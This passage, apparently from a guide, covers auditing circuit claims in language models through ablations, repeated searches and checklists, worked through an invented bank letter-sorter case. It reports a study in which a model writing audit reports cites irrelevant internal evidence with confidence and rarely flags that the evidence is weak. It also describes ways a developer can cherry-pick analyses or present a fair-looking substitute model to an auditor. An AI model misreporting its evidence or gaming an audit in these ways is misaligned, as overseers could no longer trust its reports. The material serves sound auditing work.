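The auditor may also want to know whether each of the eight heads belongs on the list. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests this by adding random connections to a circuit, then comparing the damage from removing a listed connection with the damage from removing an added one. An auditor who runs several such tests needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because eight independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive.

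In the repeated searches, the auditor should test how faithful each set of heads is, as well as count how many heads recur. *PAHQ* (2025) cites earlier work in which circuits shared 90% of their components with a hand-made reference, yet had faithfulness as low as 0% because they lacked a few essential components. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from resampled data differed in structure and were also less faithful.

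For the seventh check, the auditor should use letters dated after the developer's search, so that none could have influenced the choice of heads. The auditor should also oversample rare groups, such as joint letters.

### What the checks cost

With 1,000 letters, each tested with two names, ablating each of the 144 heads takes 288,000 runs. Ablating each of the other 136 again with the eight already ablated takes 272,000, and testing 200 random sets takes 400,000. The total is 960,000 runs, which would take less than three hours at an assumed 100 letters a second. Repeating the search adds little computing if the method averages a score for each letter, because the auditor can save the scores and resample them. Collecting real letters and having people who read Polish and Urdu check them would probably cost more than the computing.

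The same procedure on a model with 10,000 heads would take about 40 million runs. At an assumed one cent per run, it would cost about $400,000 for one behaviour and one kind of input. The procedure also requires access to change activations, which auditors at the lower assurance levels may not have.

Behavioural testing is a strong alternative for the same money. The bank's million runs could instead test more than 900 alternative names in each of the 1,000 letters. In AuditBench, the most successful tools for finding hidden behaviours didn't need access to the model's internals, so an auditor should have a specific reason for spending the money on ablations.

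### Choosing the procedure that flatters the claim

A developer can run many analyses and report only the best one. Three replacement values, three measures, two ways of dividing the model into components and four samples of letters give 72 possible analyses. If the claim were false and each analysis had an independent 5% chance of supporting it by luck, at least one would support it 97.5% of the time. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a single favourable result is still weak evidence if the auditor doesn't know how many other analyses the developer tried.

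Auditors can prevent this in their own tests by fixing the procedure in advance. For the developer's existing results, *X Hacking* (2024) suggests that a reviewer run many plausible analyses and see where the reported result falls among theirs. If the developer reports a remaining effect of 0.3 points and most reasonable analyses give between 0.8 and 1.5, the developer may have chosen the analysis for its result. The method requires access to the raw data, and the reviewer's choice of analyses may be unrepresentative.

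Other kinds of explanation can also hide unfairness. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes evidence that people can often choose a valid explanation of a decision that leaves out a sensitive attribute. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how a developer can present a fair-looking substitute that closely imitates an unfair model. An auditor who ablates the deployed model directly avoids that substitution, but could still be misled by a favourable choice of heads or letters.

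### A checklist for circuit claims

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for researchers to develop shared standards for checking interpretability claims. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found those accounts partly right but not comparable. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and turn the lessons into guidelines.

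Their checklist for minimal circuits has ten items. It asks whether a written explanation:

- claims a small circuit;
- shows that the circuit is sufficient;
- shows that it is necessary;
- shows that it is small;
- tests held-out or shifted data;
- avoids cherry-picked examples;
- uses causal interventions;
- compares the result with null baselines;
- repeats the analysis from several random starts;
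- explores ties, where the search could equally well have removed a different component.

A language model reads the explanation and marks each item as present or missing. On a toy explanation of an IOI circuit, it marked eight items as present and the last two as missing.

Lan and colleagues also sketch a system that would grade circuits from A to E, with thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.60 on a minimality score. The score would combine evidence such as whether the circuit can do the task alone, how large it is, and how much performance drops when each connection is removed. They don't grade a real circuit. The system could also misjudge redundant connections, because each would look unnecessary when removed alone.

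The checklist would be useful for spotting gaps in the developer's report, but it records only whether the report contains evidence, not whether that evidence is correct. Its robustness item also combines held-out data with shifted data, so a developer might satisfy it by testing new English letters from the same templates, without testing any Polish ones. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that passing a checklist doesn't establish that a study is right, and present their automated tool only as an illustration.

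Their invented medical example is closer to a full audit. The auditors reproduce a study of how a model recognises signs of a heart attack, and their results initially match. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the study's main claim. The bank's developer took a similar risk by measuring only the probability of the hardship queue.

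### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

A sound ablation can still end up in a poor audit report. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested whether reports written by a language model depend on the internal evidence they cite. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 600 reports, one for each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies under each of ten evidence conditions. The internal evidence came from a separate 2-billion-parameter model and included labelled features and predictions from intermediate layers. In one condition, Yoo secretly supplied the internal evidence for a different passage.

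Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. For misuse of evidence, a lower score is better.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

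Of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The model had read the passage correctly and then cited irrelevant evidence to support its reading. It cited almost as many items when they were irrelevant (9.65 per report) as when they were relevant (10.13), so the number of citations did not indicate the quality of the evidence.

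Yoo also ran a patching experiment on the 2-billion-parameter model. A location in the network counted as important only if patching it clearly outperformed patching random locations. For questions about whether a rule was obligatory, two layers met this test, but none did when Yoo changed the wording around the question. This result rests on only six pairs of prompts.

The study has other limits. The combined package contained about 23 items on average and the notes on the text about three, so the package may have been more useful because it contained more items. Yoo tested one small model as the report writer and didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The evidence packages also contained no component ablations. But the bank could still use the method by giving a second reviewer a draft report with ablation results from a different model. If the reviewer approved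 it, the review would offer little protection against a mistake in the real report.

### The bank's written finding

Suppose the developer now proposes that the bank run the sorter with the eight heads set to zero. The auditor checks whether names affect the intact sorter only through those heads, and whether zeroing the heads stops names from affecting the queue. All results below are invented.

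Before testing, the auditor sets two limits for each language. The average name effect, measured on whichever queue's probability moves most, must be at most 0.5 points, and the auditor must be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of letters change queue. The auditor finds from the hashes that the bank runs an 8-bit copy, which the developer hadn't tested, and so uses that copy throughout. With the heads zeroed, the copy chooses the same queue as staff for 90% of letters, compared with 91% before, so it can still sort letters after the ablation.

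| Language | Letters from the logs | Average effect, intact sorter | Average effect, heads zeroed | Bound on the 99th percentile, heads zeroed | Letters that change queue, heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,049 | 6.2 points | 0.4 points | 2.1 points | 0 |
| Spanish | 1,049 | 5.8 points | 0.5 points | 2.9 points | 2 |
| Polish | 1,049 | 6.5 points | 2.3 points | 19 points | 34 |
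| Urdu | 60 | 6.0 points | 0.4 points | Too few letters | 0 |

The other checks give mixed results. On English letters, the remaining effect is 0.4 points when the heads' outputs are replaced with zeros, 0.6 with averages and 1.1 with resampled values. None of 200 random sets of eight heads brings the effect below 4.8 points, and the best rival set leaves 3.7, so the developer's heads account for more of the effect than any of these sets. But in 100 repeated searches on letters in all four languages, an unlisted ninth head appears 61 times. Ablating it along with the eight reduces the effect on Polish letters from 2.3 points to 0.5.

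To test whether names affect the output only through the eight heads, the auditor holds those heads at their values for the original name and changes the name that the rest of the intact sorter processes. The output still changes by an average of 0.7 points on English letters and 2.6 points on Polish ones, so names must also affect it by at least one other route.

Name swaps on the edited sorter would have been enough to find the 34 Polish failures. The extra ablations helped by identifying a head that the developer could also remove. If the developer removes it, the auditor will need new letters in every language, because the old ones influenced the repair.

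The auditor's written finding might read:

> With the eight listed heads set to zero, the 8-bit sorter met both limits on English and Spanish letters. It failed both limits on Polish letters, where changing the customer's name changed the queue in 34 of 1,049 cases. The bank supplied too few Urdu letters to support a conclusion. This finding applies to the weights and letter template identified by the attached hashes, and to letters like those received between June and October 2026. It lapses if the bank changes the weights, the template or the steps before sorting.

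The evidence would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that when the eight heads are set to zero, changing the customer's name changes the queue for fewer than 0.3% of English letters like those sampled. Because the auditor found another route, the evidence would not show that the sorter uses customers' names only through those heads.
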